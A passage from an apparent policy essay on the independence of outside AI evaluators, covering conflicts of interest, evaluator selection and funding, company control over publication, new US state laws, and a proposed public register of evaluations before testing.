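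AEF-1 also doesn't forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns in it. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, under the heart specialists' rule, a tie to a competitor would count as relevant, and the evaluator could not vote on the conclusion.

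An earlier post by Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), extends the complaint about METR's donors and staff ties to many of the Forum's other members. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies had such ties with their inspectors, and applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew about all the conflicts would trust the assessment materially less.

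This is a fair test of credibility, but it can't show that a finding was wrong, and few experts would pass a strict version. Charnock and colleagues think that barring everyone with past ties to a leading AI company would be impractical because so few people have the necessary skills. They discuss three milder measures, which are waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, rotation between assessments, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Waiting periods make recruitment harder, and rotation means each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, also signed the Forum's letter, a sign of how small the field is.

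### Who hires the evaluator and who controls the report

In most AI evaluations, the company being evaluated still chooses its evaluator, as issuers of securities chose their credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies also decide whether to be evaluated at all. They want a law requiring companies to pay into a fund, whose administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. Some of them belong to organisations that evaluate AI, which might benefit from such a system but would lose the ability to choose their clients.

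The new state laws do not go that far. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, but each developer hires its own auditor. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluators, but no company has to use one. Connecticut will run a pilot programme with up to five evaluators. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

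Publication is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both companies have secrets worth protecting, and a detailed report of a weakness could help an attacker. But the tobacco companies' lawyers also had a legitimate form of confidentiality, and they stretched it to cover damaging research.

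The Forum's answer is to let a company remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential material for removal but not hide poor results, and it tells readers if the removals affect its conclusions. These rules matter most for evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe them without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

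### Institutes, conferences and a missing register

Government AI institutes have concentrated on testing methods. In July 2026 their international network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose, run and debug tests, but has no section on funding or conflicts of interest. Canada's institute goes a little further in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which proposes that evaluators signal their conflicts of interest. The UN's scientific panel still lacks the itemised declarations its critics have asked for.

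The NeurIPS conference has asked authors since 2020 to declare their funding and competing interests in accepted papers. A false funding statement is harder to catch than machine-written text because no software can detect it from the wording. Checking would require comparing declarations with funders' grant lists, which only some funders publish.

None of these bodies has adopted anything like trial registration. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies that can choose when to be evaluated may wait until they expect a good result. If evaluators had to fill in a public register before testing began, readers could see how many evaluations had started and which had never produced a report. The register would also stop a company or an evaluator from quietly changing which test counted as the main one.

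Neither the Forum's letter nor SecureBio's published principles include this requirement. The international network's guidance comes closest, since it tells evaluators to decide what they are testing for before they begin and to mention this in their report. But outsiders would see the plan only when the report came out, and there would be no public record of an evaluation without a report.
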